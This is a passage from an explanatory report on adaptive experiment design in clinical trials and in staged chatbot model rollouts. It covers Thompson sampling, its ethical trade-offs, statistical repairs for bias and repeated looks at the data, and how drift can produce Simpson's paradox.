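These trials showed that hospitals can run adaptive allocation, but not how much it helped patients. I-SPY 2 also dropped weak drugs, added new ones and "graduated" promising ones to further testing, which Robertson and colleagues consider arguably its main feature. Shifting the odds can spare some patients a weak drug before the trial drops it, and dropping it spares all later patients. No trial with fixed odds ran alongside to separate the two effects.

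Adapting by group could help someone like Lan a lot. Suppose the chatbot company ran a separate Thompson rule for people who write in Vietnamese. On the first day, 250 of them would use each version. If the first day's results matched the long-run rates, with the new version helping 54% and the current one 70%, the chance of getting the new version on the second day would fall to about one in 10,000. About 250 people in this group would get the new version that week, compared with 2,700 under the adaptive rule in the earlier example. A model like BATTLE's might react more slowly, because other users' good results with the new version would raise its estimate of how well that version works for this group.

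This protection depends on sorting people correctly. *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Thall, Fox and Wathen, 2014) describes a sarcoma trial that set the odds using each patient's tumor type and history of radiotherapy. Staff entered this information wrongly for many patients, which substantially changed the odds in two of the four groups. The odds still favored the better treatment, but only because the same treatment happened to be better in all four groups. In the chatbot example, the best version depends on the user's language, so a similar mistake would send people to the wrong version.

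The benefit of adaptive allocation also depends on the number of arms. Robertson and colleagues see little opportunity for an adaptive two-arm trial to beat an equal split on both patient benefit and statistical quality. With several arms, an adaptive rule can sometimes do better on both, because it moves patients away from weak treatments and collects more data on the promising ones. A company that compares one new model with its current one is therefore in the less favorable two-arm case.

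### When the rule favors the wrong arm

An adaptive rule can also give most patients the worse treatment by bad luck. If the better treatment has a few early failures, the rule assigns it to fewer people, which leaves less new data to correct the mistake.

Thall and colleagues simulated trials of up to 200 patients in which one treatment worked for 25% of people and the other for 35%. On average, Thompson sampling gave 66 more patients the better treatment than the worse one. But in 14% of the trials, at least 20 more patients got the worse treatment, and in the most extreme 2.5%, at least 164 more did. When the first 20 patients had equal odds of getting either treatment, the chance of an excess of 20 or more on the worse one fell to 8.4%. Robertson and colleagues report that this chance was as high as 43% in other simulations by Thall's group, depending on the success rates.

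Robertson and colleagues replied that this is a problem with particular rules and settings. They simulated trials of 200 patients with the same 25% and 35% success rates, but without early stopping. The table shows some of the results.

| Rule | Chance of over 20 more patients on the worse arm | Average extra patients on the better arm | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split in blocks | 0% | 0 | 60 |
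| Coin flip for each patient | 6.9% | 0 | 60 |
| Thompson sampling | 13.7% | 95 | 65 |
| Forward-looking Gittins index, blocks of 5 | 11.1% | 114 | 66 |
| Thall–Wathen, c = 1/2 | 8.5% | 74 | 64 |
| Thall–Wathen, c = i/(2n) | 3.8% | 50 | 63 |
| Play-the-winner urn | 1.1% | 14 | 61 |
| Rosenberger's target, biased coin | 0.3% | 17 | 61 |
| Better arm for everyone | 0% | 200 | 70 |

Thompson sampling's risk of a large imbalance toward the worse treatment fell to 4.2% with 654 patients, enough for an equal split to have 80% power. The risk also falls as the gap between the treatments widens, so the imbalance is most likely when it usually does the least harm. Once the better treatment worked for more than about 40% of patients, a coin flip was more likely than any of the adaptive rules to produce such an imbalance.

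The reply shows that the 43% should not count against adaptive allocation in general. But the urn and Rosenberger's target avoid the risk largely by moving few patients. They gain about one of the ten extra successes that would come from knowing the better treatment in advance, while Thompson sampling gains five. The comparison with coin flips is also a lenient test of the adaptive rules, since a fixed trial can prevent imbalance altogether by randomizing in blocks, as Thall and colleagues did.

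A rollout with thousands of users a day is much less likely to get the overall comparison wrong by chance, but a rule that adapts separately for a very small group could still get that group's comparison wrong. Under a single rule for all users, the main danger for Lan is still that her interests differ from the majority's.

### Patients in the trial and patients treated later

The main argument for adaptive allocation has always been ethical. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Thompson worried about "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment. Many ethicists use *equipoise*, or genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better, to justify randomizing patients. Results that favor one treatment reduce that uncertainty while the trial is still running.

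Sim (2019) argues in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that shifting the odds is only a partial response, because some patients still get the treatment that seems worse. Ware preferred to switch everyone at once for a similar reason. If the odds change gradually, a trial can spend a long time at very unequal odds, occasionally giving someone a treatment that already looks inferior.

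Robertson and colleagues answer that unequal odds need not violate equipoise if equipoise means honest disagreement among experts, who don't have to be evenly divided. This answers the objection that adapting is unethical in itself, but it does not show that adapting is better than stopping the trial.

Adaptive rules also treat patients differently according to when they join. Later patients are more likely to get the better treatment because the rule uses the results of earlier ones. *Clinical trialist perspectives on the ethics of adaptive clinical trials* lists fairness between early and late participants among the ethical concerns. In a rollout, people who use the chatbot on the first day are in the same position as the early patients.

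Whether a shorter fixed trial would do less harm, as opponents of adaptive allocation often argue, depends on which treatment people outside the trial get. With the earlier success rates of 25% and 35%, an equal-split trial of 654 patients puts 327 on the worse treatment. An idealized trial that gives 85% of its patients the better treatment needs about 1,200 patients for the same precision, according to the variance formula above, and puts about 180 on the worse one. Even if everyone who comes after the shorter trial gets the better treatment, the longer trial produces about 15 more successes among the same 1,200 people.

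But suppose the trial enrolls only one patient in ten, and the other nine get the old treatment until the results are in. If the new treatment is better, enrolling about 540 more patients makes roughly 4,900 people outside the trial wait for it. About 490 fewer of them are treated successfully as a result, far more than the 15 extra successes inside the trial. If the old treatment is better, the people outside lose nothing by waiting.

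Robertson and colleagues use the term *patient horizon* for everyone who stands to benefit from a trial's conclusions, whether or not they take part in it. Good evidence matters most for coronary artery disease, where almost all of these people are outside the trial, while the case for adapting is stronger for a rare childhood cancer, where many are inside it. A staged rollout can seem closer to the rare cancer, because a company can include every current user in the experiment. But if the company then launches the new version and keeps it for a year, far more people will use it after the experiment than did during the test week.

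### What else protects a trial patient

Changing the odds of assignment to each treatment is awkward in a hospital trial. Robertson and colleagues knew of no company in Britain that offered adaptive randomization as a standard service, so trial teams had to pay for each change as an amendment to the trial. A software company can change its traffic split in minutes, but it may have few of a trial's protections, and adaptive allocation does not replace them.

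Trial patients normally have to give informed consent and can refuse. Adaptive allocation complicates consent, because telling a patient the current odds may reveal which treatment is ahead. Both American ECMO trials asked for consent only after random assignment, and only from parents whose infants had been assigned to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to spare distressed parents a confusing choice. Berry objected that the other parents never learned about a treatment that might have saved their child.

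Chatbot users are often in a similar position to those other parents. They have usually accepted general terms of service and may not know that a test is running or that another version exists. GitLab's rule lets selected customers stay on the old model, which is closer to a right to refuse but does not cover everyone. Most users risk much less than a newborn on a ventilator. They can also ask again or use another service, but those options are less help to someone who acts on medical advice without realizing it is bad.

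Many trials also have an independent committee that reviews the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. Ware at first thought his small trial did not need outside oversight, but later wrote that an external group might have given valuable advice. In the Copilot experiments, the teams that built the models decided when to stop tests of their own work.

Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, drew on a workshop with 113 participants, including statisticians, ethicists, regulators and patients. They recommend that researchers justify their choice of a fixed or adaptive design by the value of the evidence, the avoidable harm to participants and the use of scarce resources, rather than treat either design as the default. They emphasize writing stopping rules before the trial begins, so that nobody has to decide after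 seeing the results how much harm is too much. If analysts look at interim data often, strict barriers must keep what they learn from influencing how others run the trial.

Berry showed that the Boston trial's stopping rule could have given everyone the treatment with the higher death rate. If four of six infants had died on one treatment and three of four on the other, the trial would have stopped and switched everyone to the second. Companies use similar rules, such as guardrails and automatic rollbacks. These can protect people who write in Vietnamese only if someone has decided in advance to count their failed conversations separately.

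## Why do ordinary estimates fail after adaptive allocation, and what repairs them?

An adaptive rule lets an arm's early results decide how much more data that arm collects. This is enough to make a plain average wrong. Imagine an arm that succeeds exactly half the time. The experimenter tries it once, and tries it again only if the first trial succeeds. Half the time she sees a single failure and records a success rate of 0. A quarter of the time she sees two successes and records 1, and a quarter of the time she sees a success and then a failure and records 0.5. Over many repetitions, the recorded rates average

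½ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.375,

although the true rate is 0.5. More data dilute a lucky start, while an unlucky start stays as it is.

The same bias appears in much milder designs. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with two identical arms that splits the first half of people equally, then gives 90% of the rest the arm that is ahead. On average, each arm's sample mean comes out too low. Suppose the imaginary chatbot company did this over two days with two versions that both help 70% of users. Each version's measured success rate would be about 0.09 percentage points too low on average. In a separate experiment on only the 500 people a day who write in Vietnamese, the bias would be about 0.4 points. These errors are small, but a larger experiment would not make them negligible relative to the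 margin of error, because both shrink at the same rate.

With identical arms, the two biases cancel when the company subtracts one rate from the other. If one arm is worse, the rule usually gives it fewer people, so its average falls further below its true rate and the estimated gap is too large. In simulations with three arms, Hadad and colleagues found that the bias in the worst arm was largest when the arms differed only slightly. When they differed a lot, the rule dropped the worst arm so quickly that most of its data came from before the results had much influence on the odds.

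### Dividing by the odds

Inverse probability weighting removes this bias if every person had some chance of getting the arm. Suppose the experimenter now runs the second trial with probability 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. The weighted estimate divides a success in the second trial by the probability of running that trial, counts a missing trial as zero, and always divides the total by two.

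| Results | Probability | Ordinary average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 20% | 1 | 1.125 |
| Success, failure | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Success, no second trial | 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Failure, success | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Failure, failure | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, no second trial | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all cases | | 0.425 | 0.5 |

The weighted estimates average exactly 0.5, but one experiment in twenty produces an estimated success rate of 250%, because a success that had only a 20% chance of being observed counts five times. The typical error (root mean square) is 0.63 for the weighted estimate and 0.43 for the ordinary average, so someone who runs the experiment only once might reasonably prefer the ordinary average, even though it is biased.

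Large weights also distort the shape of the errors. In the 90/10 design, second-half observations get a weight of 10 if their arm is behind and 1.1 if it is ahead. An arm's estimate is therefore more precise when the arm had early luck. Across many repetitions, this mix of precise and imprecise estimates has more extreme values than a bell curve with the same average and spread, and the usual 95% interval relies on the bell curve.

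### Trouble when the arms are nearly equal

A standard test divides the observed difference by its standard error and compares the ratio with a bell curve. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, proved that under Thompson sampling and other common bandit rules, this ratio does not follow a bell curve when the arms are equally good, even with very large batches of people. If one arm is better, the rule eventually settles on it, so every repetition of the experiment ends with much the same split. If the arms are equal, early luck sends most people to arm A in one repetition and to arm B in another.

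Exact ties are rare, but the problem also arises when the difference is small compared with the noise in the outcomes. In simulations of such cases with 25 batches, Zhang and colleagues found that standard 95% intervals contained the true difference less than 95% of the time. This matters to a company testing model versions, because a new version that has passed every offline check may well perform about as well as the old one.

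How badly a standard test fails depends on the allocation rule and how long it runs. If the chatbot company split its users equally on the first day, used Thompson sampling on the second and then stopped, a standard test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 5.5% of the time. Longer experiments can have higher false-positive rates. Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, report a rate of 10.8% instead of the intended 5% in a simulation where both arms succeeded 70% of the time.

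### Looking at the results every day

Checking results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm, even when the allocation is fixed. Suppose the company splits users 50/50 between two identical versions, runs a standard test every night for a week and stops at the first significant result. The chance of a false alarm during the week is about 17%. An adaptive rollout with repeated checks needs a correction for those checks as well as one for the bias that adaptive allocation causes in the sample means, because neither correction fixes both problems.

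However, a company that releases a possibly harmful version has to check the results during the test, and it may stop for a reason that isn't statistical. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (Liang and Bojinov, 2023) gives the example of stopping a test once 10,000 customers have left. The stopping time then depends on the data, so an interval designed for a preset sample size is no longer guaranteed to have its stated coverage.

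### Repairs within the design and the analysis

A simple precaution is to set a minimum allocation probability, which statisticians call *clipping*. If every version always gets at least 5% of users, no weight can exceed 20. However, the minimum also means that some people are always assigned to the version with the worse results so far. At the chatbot company this would be 500 people a day, and with a gap of three points, 15 fewer of them would get help. When the new version is winning overall, the minimum helps some Vietnamese writers, because it keeps 25 of them a day on the old version, which serves them better.

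Clipping keeps every allocation probability above a fixed minimum, so both arms keep producing data, but the analysis must still account for how unevenly they do so. The proof by Zhang and colleagues covers clipped Thompson sampling, and Hadad and colleagues point out that allocation can keep varying from one repetition to the next even with such a minimum.

*Doubly robust* estimators reduce the noise from weighting by starting with a guess. Let m be a guess at an arm's success rate, made only from earlier people's results, and let e be the probability that this person gets the arm. The person then contributes

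m + (outcome − m)/e

if she gets the arm, and just m if she does not. The large weight now applies only to the difference between her outcome and the guess. With a guess of 0.5 in the two-trial example, the typical error falls from 0.63 to 0.51. The guess can be poor without causing bias, as long as the experimenter knows the true allocation probabilities.

This still leaves errors that don't follow a bell curve, so Hadad and colleagues multiply each contribution by a further weight and divide by the sum of these weights. In the simplest version, this weight is proportional to √e, the square root of the person's chance of getting the arm. Someone who had a 5% chance counts 20 times under ordinary inverse probability weighting, but about 4.5 times here. Each person then contributes the same amount to the variance however the odds moved, so the errors follow a bell curve again in large experiments.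 Hadad and colleagues also propose a version that adjusts the weights further to give narrower intervals.

The method assumes the company has recorded every allocation probability and that the probability of assigning someone to any arm does not fall too fast. In the simulations, the minimum probability was t^(−0.7)/3 for the t-th person, or about one in 9,500 by the 100,000th. When the arms differed widely, the worst of the three got only about 50 people, yet the intervals covered the truth about as often as intended. The extra weights reintroduce a small bias that disappears as the experiment grows. The interval is valid only at a sample size the company fixed in advance, and the theory assumes outcomes do not drift over time. When the arms differed clearly, the ordinary average often had a smaller error than the weighted estimate, so a company might use the ordinary average as its best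 guess and the weighted estimate for its interval.

Zhang and colleagues propose another method, which suits a company that changes its split once a night. The assignment odds are constant within a day, so each day is a small fixed experiment. They calculate the difference between the arms for each day, divide it by that day's standard error, add up the T daily results and divide the total by √T. The result follows a bell curve when the daily batches are large, even if the arms are equal and the split never settles.

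This requires enough people on both arms every day, and the standard formula assumes equal noise in both. The method still works when drift affects both versions equally. It loses some power because a day with a 95/5 split counts as much as a day with an even split, despite containing less information. In simulations with batches of 25, it controlled false positives better than the adaptively weighted estimator when there were fewer than about 300 people. From about 500 people on, the weighted estimator also had the right error rate and slightly more power.

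To handle repeated looks, the company can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals C(1), C(2), C(3) and so on that satisfies

Pr(C(t) contains the true effect at every time t) ≥ 95%.

An ordinary 95% interval has 95% coverage at each t taken separately. With a confidence sequence, the company can check the results after every user and stop for any reason, and the chance that any of the intervals misses the true value is still at most 5%. Netflix, Microsoft and Adobe have begun exploring such methods for their experiments, according to Liang and Bojinov.

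Earlier confidence sequences for adaptive experiments required every arm to keep some fixed minimum probability, which Thompson sampling does not do. Liang and Bojinov remove this requirement by mixing the bandit rule with a coin flip. For two arms, their *mixture adaptive design* gives the t-th person an arm with probability

π(t) = δ(t)/2 + (1 − δ(t)) × (the bandit's probability).

The company chooses the series δ(t) before the experiment. When δ = 1, every assignment is a coin flip, and when δ is small, the bandit makes almost all of them. If δ(t) falls more slowly than t^(−1/4), the intervals narrow to the true average effect, and they will eventually exclude zero if that effect settles at a nonzero value. The theory also requires outcomes to be bounded, as they are when each person either gets help or does not, and the variance of the estimates not to vanish. The guarantee is approximate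 early on, and Liang and Bojinov generally found the intervals tight enough to be informative after about 1,000 people.

The coin flips expose more users to the worse version. With δ(t) = t^(−0.24), they would decide 11% of assignments around the 10,000th user and 7% around the 70,000th. Even if the bandit itself always chose the better version, the coin flips would put about 3,200 people on the worse one over the company's week, compared with 35,000 in the fixed test.

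Another advantage is that the intervals describe the average effect on the people in the experiment, without assuming they are a random sample of a larger population. This is the right quantity for deciding whether a release is harming its current users. It is less helpful for predicting the effects of a full launch if later users differ from the early ones.

### What each repair costs in width

The table applies these methods to the company's adaptive week, when the new version's share rose from 50% to 95%. The margins come from each method's formula, taking the shares as given and assuming success rates of 73% and 70%.

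| Analysis | Margin of error | When the 95% holds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 50/50 test, standard formula | ±0.7 points | At the planned end |
| Adaptive week, standard formula | ±0.8 points | Not reliably |
| Inverse probability weighting | ±2.0 points | Not reliably |
| Doubly robust, no extra weights | ±1.1 points | Not reliably |
| Doubly robust, weights of √e | ±0.9 points | At the planned end |
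| Day by day | ±0.9 points | At the planned end |
| Confidence sequence | ±1.7 points | At any time |

For an effect of three points, all of these intervals exclude zero. A company that plans to analyze the data once, at the end of the week, loses only about 0.2 points of precision compared with the fixed test, but one that wants the option to stop at any time loses much more.

Subtracting a constant from every outcome looks like a minor detail, but it can change the conclusion. Outcomes here are 0 or 1, and the confidence sequence in the table first subtracts 0.7 from each. This makes the weighted numbers smaller but leaves the difference between the versions unchanged. Without the subtraction, the formula in Liang and Bojinov's paper gives a margin of 3.1 points, and the company would be unable to rule out that the new version had no effect.

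### Rerunning the experiment on a computer

Newer methods use simulation to find how the ordinary average is distributed, rather than trying to restore the bell curve. The company knows its own allocation rule, so it can simulate the whole experiment thousands of times.

*Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) tests a possible value for an arm's success rate by simulating the experiment as if that value were true. It rejects the value if the observed average lies far out in either tail of the simulated averages. The confidence interval contains every value that is not rejected.

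A simulation also needs the success rates of the other arms, which nobody knows. Using the observed rates is not safe. In an experiment that split people equally for the first half and then gave everyone the leading arm, this produced error rates up to 12% larger than intended. Cho and colleagues therefore set the other arms' success rates slightly too high, which they call *simulation with optimism*. In the simulations, the allocation rule then assigns fewer people to the arm under test, which makes that arm's average more variable and the test more cautious. The amount added to an arm's rate shrinks as that arm collects more data.

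The method was tested on simulated data and on an earlier survey experiment in which 1,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw different wordings of a ballot measure. The intervals were up to 50% narrower than those of the next best method. Most of the gain was for arms that the allocation rule had mostly stopped using, while intervals for the best arms in the survey became wider by at most 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a company's rollout, the arm that falls out of use is often the old version, and the company needs a good estimate of that arm to know how much difference the new version has made.

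The proof covers rules that explore first and then commit to one arm, rules that pick the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, and rules that keep a fixed share of random assignment when one arm is clearly best. A company also has to be able to rerun its allocation rule exactly. If an engineer changed the split by hand because of complaints, the simulation would need a rule for when engineers make such changes.

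Li, Rafferty and colleagues use simulation in a simpler way, to correct the cut-off of a familiar test. They pool the data from all arms, simulate the experiment as if every arm had that same distribution of outcomes, and replace the textbook cut-off with one that 5% of the simulated results exceed. This reduced the false-positive rate from 10.8% to 4.9%. The method assumes that arms with the same average outcome also have the same distribution of outcomes. It corrects a test of "no difference" but doesn't provide an interval for the size of the effect.

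A company may also want to know how well the adaptive rule itself performs. In *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) estimate the average outcome that a rule would produce over a given number of people, which depends on both the versions being compared and the rule. One week of results is not enough to determine this average, because the same rule could have sent most users to the other version if the early results had differed by chance.

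Bandit Simulation for Inference fits a model of each arm's outcomes to the data, runs the allocation rule many times in that model, and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in the fitted model. It does not divide by allocation probabilities, and it can evaluate a rule that the company has not yet used. It requires that the original experiment assigned enough people to each arm and that outcomes follow the same distribution throughout. In tests that included data from a trial of payments for answering phone surveys in Uganda, its intervals covered the true average as often as intended, while those from standard methods often fell short. The chatbot company could use this method to decide whether to adopt the rule for its next release, but it would still need a separate estimate of the new version's effect on people who write in Vietnamese.

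### Personalized rules that never settle

A *contextual bandit* uses features of each person, such as language, to set the odds of assigning them to each arm. It predicts each arm's outcome from those features with a model, usually a simple one. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) shows that if the model is wrong, the rule can end up with very different odds depending on chance in the early data.

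The example uses LinUCB, a popular algorithm that fits a straight line to each arm's outcomes and chooses the arm with the highest optimistic prediction. Each person has a feature x that is either −4 or 1, with equal probability. The average outcome is 1/2 in the good arm and 1/12 in the bad arm, whatever the value of x. But the algorithm's lines have to pass through the origin, so they can't be flat at 1/2 or 1/12.

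Suppose the algorithm has mostly used the good arm for people with x = 1. It then fits a rising line, which predicts a very poor outcome at x = −4, so it gives people there the bad arm and never collects enough data to reveal the mistake. If it has mostly used the good arm at x = −4, it fits a falling line and gives the bad arm to people with x = 1 instead. Either mistake sustains itself, and about half of all people get the bad arm.

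Guo and Xu ran the algorithm 2,500 times for 10,000 steps each, and the assignment odds at x = −4 ended up near one of two values. Inverse probability weighting still gave estimates centered on the true value, but they did not follow a bell curve, even though every arm always had at least a 1% chance of being chosen. The estimates did follow a bell curve when assignment was completely random.

This example is artificial, and a competent analyst would include an intercept, but no simple model of how thousands of kinds of chatbot users respond to a new version will be exactly right either. Guo and Xu recommend rules that change the assignment probabilities smoothly with the predictions, instead of jumping to whichever arm is ahead, and that keep each probability above a fixed minimum. They also show that bandits that ignore personal features become stable under fairly mild conditions. If the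 chatbot company used such a bandit to gain that stability, people like Lan would be worse off, because the rule would ignore language.

### Which errors researchers check

The review by Song and colleagues covers 36 studies of inference after adaptive allocation in health research. For each property, it counts how many of the studies where that property was relevant measured it numerically. Studies measured power most often (26 of 32), followed by the false-positive rate (23 of 32). Only 8 of 35 measured the bias of the estimate, and 5 of 12 measured how often the confidence intervals contained the true value.

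A method with the correct false-positive rate can still overestimate the gain from a new version. This matters to software companies because a release decision usually depends on the size of the effect. If the new version costs twice as much to run, the company needs to know how much better it is to decide whether to launch it.

Song et al. searched for studies that mentioned hypothesis tests, so they may have missed work that deals mainly with estimation. Hadad et al., Zhang et al. and Cho et al. all measured coverage or error rates in their own simulations, but Song et al. found little evidence from practice. Of the 36 studies, 33 concerned clinical trials or dose-response experiments, and only five were applied studies. One of the five analyzed its long-term results with conventional methods and reported no correction for the adaptive allocation.

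### The trade-off between regret and precision

None of these repairs can recover information that the experiment never collected. Bandit researchers call the total loss in outcomes, compared with giving everyone the best arm, an experiment's *regret*. *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* (Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2023) shows that minimizing regret makes it harder to measure the difference between arms, because some arms get too few observations.

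With two arms, simple arithmetic shows why. Let N be the number of people on the worse arm, Δ the gap between the arms and σ² the variance of an outcome. The regret is Δ × N. The variance of the estimated gap is at least σ²/N, however many people are on the better arm. Multiplying the two gives

regret × variance ≥ Δσ²,

which does not depend on N. Halving the regret therefore at least doubles the smallest variance the company can hope for.

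In the chatbot example, the fixed test has a regret of 1,050 people who do not get help and a margin of error of 0.7 points. With 5,000 people on the worse version, the regret falls to 150 and the margin grows to 1.3 points. With 500, the regret is 15, but the margin is 4 points, so the company could no longer tell that the new version was better. The most efficient bandit rules give the worse arm to even fewer people, and that number grows only with the logarithm of the total.

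Simchi-Levi and Wang call a design *Pareto optimal* if no other design improves either power or regret without worsening the other. They derive a condition that identifies such designs and propose an adjustable one that lets the experimenter choose how much regret to accept for more precision. The mathematics does not determine that choice, which depends, as with a trial's patient horizon, on how many people the result will apply to afterwards.

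The trade-off between regret and precision depends on what the experimenter can observe. In *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, Xie, Cao and Xu (2026) study experiments that choose combinations of options, which in a chatbot might be a model, a prompt and a search tool. They find that observing how each part performs, not just the total, allows a better balance between the two, mainly because the estimates improve.

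Differences between people may remove the conflict between regret and precision. According to *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024), Duan and colleagues argue that an experiment can achieve the best possible regret and precision together if participants' characteristics are diverse enough. Intuitively, if different people do best on different arms, a rule that serves everyone well keeps using all the arms. But suppose the chatbot company's rule learned to give nearly all Vietnamese writers the current version and nearly everyone else the new one. Both versions would collect plenty of data, but almost everyone within each language group would have the same version, leaving few people to compare. The company would have to infer the new version's effect on Vietnamese writers from a model of how other people respond to it.

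## What happens when usage changes while traffic is shifting?

*Drift* is a change over time in who uses a system, how they use it, or how often bad outcomes occur. For example, students arrive at a chatbot when term starts, or a news story leads thousands of people to ask about the same illness. Drift affects both versions alike if the traffic split stays constant, but it can make the safer version look more harmful if the split is changing.

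Suppose a second company's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a week, and the company counts those that end in harm, such as dangerous medical advice. The new version gets 10% of conversations in the first week and 90% in the second. In the second week, a health scare brings in many medical questions, which both versions handle badly.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 900 of 90,000 (1.0%) | 80 of 10,000 (0.8%) |
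| Week 2 | 400 of 10,000 (4.0%) | 3,240 of 90,000 (3.6%) |
| Both weeks | 1,300 of 100,000 (1.30%) | 3,320 of 100,000 (3.32%) |

The new version does less harm than the old one in each week, but in the totals it appears to do more than twice as much. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. Nine-tenths of the new version's conversations took place in the bad week, compared with one-tenth of the old version's, so the totals mostly compare a bad week with a good one. The standard 95% interval wrongly puts the new version's added harm at between 1.9 and 2.2 points. More users would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

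Comparing the versions within each week gives the right answer. The new version's harm rate is 0.2 percentage points lower in the first week and 0.4 points lower in the second, an average of 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 0.22. A 50/50 split in both weeks would have cut the margin to 0.13. An unequal split would also have avoided the reversal if it had stayed the same in both weeks. With 10% of conversations going to the new version each week, for example, its overall harm rate would have been 2.2%, compared with 2.5% for the old version.

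Much less drift would have been enough to mislead the company. If the new version always does 0.3 points less harm and both rates rise by d points in the second week, the difference between the totals is

−0.3 + (0.9 − 0.1) × d.

The new version looks worse as soon as d exceeds about 0.4 points.

### Preset schedules and adaptive rules

The reversal would have happened whatever the company's reason for choosing 10% and 90%, even if it had fixed those shares months earlier. With Apple's seven-day schedule, 53% of the new version's traffic comes on the last day, when nobody is assigned to the old version. If that day is a Sunday, comparing the totals largely means comparing Sunday users with weekday users.

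An adaptive rule adds another problem because the traffic split then depends on the drifting outcomes. Suppose the second company gives 90% of the next week's traffic to whichever version has the lower total harm rate so far. In the third week, the rule switches most people back to the old version. If the weekly harm rates stay at 4.0% for the old version and 3.6% for the new one, it takes four more weeks for the new version's total rate to become the lower one. Over those four weeks, about 1,280 more conversations end in harm than if the new version had kept its 90% share.

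Drift can also make one version look better when the versions are identical. If outcomes are improving for everyone, the version with a lucky start gets more of the later traffic, when outcomes are better, which raises its average further. If outcomes are getting worse, the leader's average falls, and the rule may switch back and forth between versions.

In *Best of Three Worlds*, Fiez, Nassif and colleagues (2024) report such failures in Amazon's marketing tests. They gave half the traffic to Thompson sampling and half to their own method, which splits people equally between arms and drops an arm only when a confidence interval shows that it is behind. In one live test with four arms, their method dropped the first arm after two weeks, while Thompson sampling ended up giving that arm nearly all its traffic. Results for all the arms improved from about day 30, but by then Thompson sampling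 was hardly using the other three, so their averages still reflected the earlier, worse period.

In another experiment, Thompson sampling gave most people the arm with the lowest estimated reward, and anyone running a standard statistical test midway through would have concluded that this arm was the best. Fiez and colleagues picked these cases from dozens of experiments because they were interesting, so they don't show how often Thompson sampling fails.

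In *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation*, Che, Jiang and colleagues (2024) simulated experiments with ten batches of 100 people, using 241 settings based on 78 real experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS. A variant of Thompson sampling designed to find the best arm made better final choices than an equal split in only 51.8% of the settings. A method that replans the rest of the experiment after every batch did so in 60.5%. A chatbot company would have far larger batches, so chance would matter less, but adaptive rules could still favor the wrong model because of temporary results.

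### False positives in clinical trials

Drift also happens in clinical trials. *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2017) reports that the BATTLE trial recruited lung cancer patients for three years and that more smokers joined in the later part. The paper simulates trials of 100 patients in which all treatments are equally good and the success rate rises steadily from 30%, as might happen while surgeons learn a new technique.

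With a fixed equal split, drift did not raise the false-positive rate. Robertson and colleagues report that it did with some adaptive rules in two-arm trials with groups of ten patients. As upward drift over the trial increased from zero to 24 percentage points, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to almost 25% with the forward-looking Gittins index rule, and from about 9% to almost 15% with the Thall–Wathen rule. With Rosenberger's target, the rate stayed just above 5%, probably because that rule moves fewer patients.

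Villar and colleagues concluded that the success rate has to change by more than about 25% before drift seriously affects even the rules that favor patients most. That threshold may be reassuring for a trial of 100 patients, but not for a large rollout. As the number of users grows, the margin of error shrinks but the bias does not, because it depends on how much outcomes and traffic shares change. A small drift that would go unnoticed in a trial can therefore produce a highly significant wrong answer in a rollout.

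### Comparing people from the same period

The within-week comparison is called *blocking by period*, or stratified analysis. In one set of simulated trials that Villar and colleagues cite, success rates rose by 12 points and adaptive allocation produced too many false positives. Analyzing each stage separately removed the excess.

The split has to stay constant within each block, as in the day-by-day method of Zhang and colleagues, though usage can vary between morning and evening. Inverse probability weighting also corrects for changes in usage. In the example, it counts the new version's 80 harmful conversations in the first week as 800 and its 3,240 in the second as 3,600. The total is 4,400 harmful conversations in 200,000, which gives the correct rate of 2.2%.

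Another remedy is a *re-randomization test*. The analyst assumes that every conversation would have ended the same way with either version. She keeps the outcomes in their original order, reruns the random assignment thousands of times, and checks how unusual the actual result is compared with the reruns. If the allocation rule was adaptive, she also recalculates the traffic split in each rerun. Every rerun contains the same drift, so drift alone cannot make the actual result look unusual.

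In the example, 4,620 conversations ended in harm. If the version made no difference, the reruns would assign an average of 3,374 of these to the new version, because it had most of the traffic in the bad week. The actual number was 3,320, and only about 0.4% of reruns give a number that low. The test therefore indicates that the new version is safer, even though its total harm rate is far higher. Robertson and colleagues warn that such tests can have much less power than standard ones when the allocation probabilities vary widely.

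Both remedies need people on each version at the same time. A *concurrent control* is a group randomly assigned to the old treatment during the same period as the people it is compared with. Villar and colleagues propose a rule for trials with several new treatments that always gives the control at least an equal share of participants, and they found it robust to several kinds of drift.

Suppose the second company had switched everyone to the new version in the second week. Its harm rate would have risen from 1.0% for most users in the first week to 3.6% for everyone in the second, and the company might well have withdrawn the new version even though it was safer. Keeping 10% of conversations on the old version led to about 40 more harmful conversations that week, but it let the company see that the new version had not caused the increase.

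The Amazon method also keeps a concurrent control until it drops an arm. With only two arms, however, it amounts to a 50/50 test with a valid rule for stopping early. It assumes that the gaps between the arms' success rates are fairly stable even when the rates themselves change. This was usually true in Amazon's data, but the method can still drop an arm that would have done better later.

### Adaptive rules designed for drift

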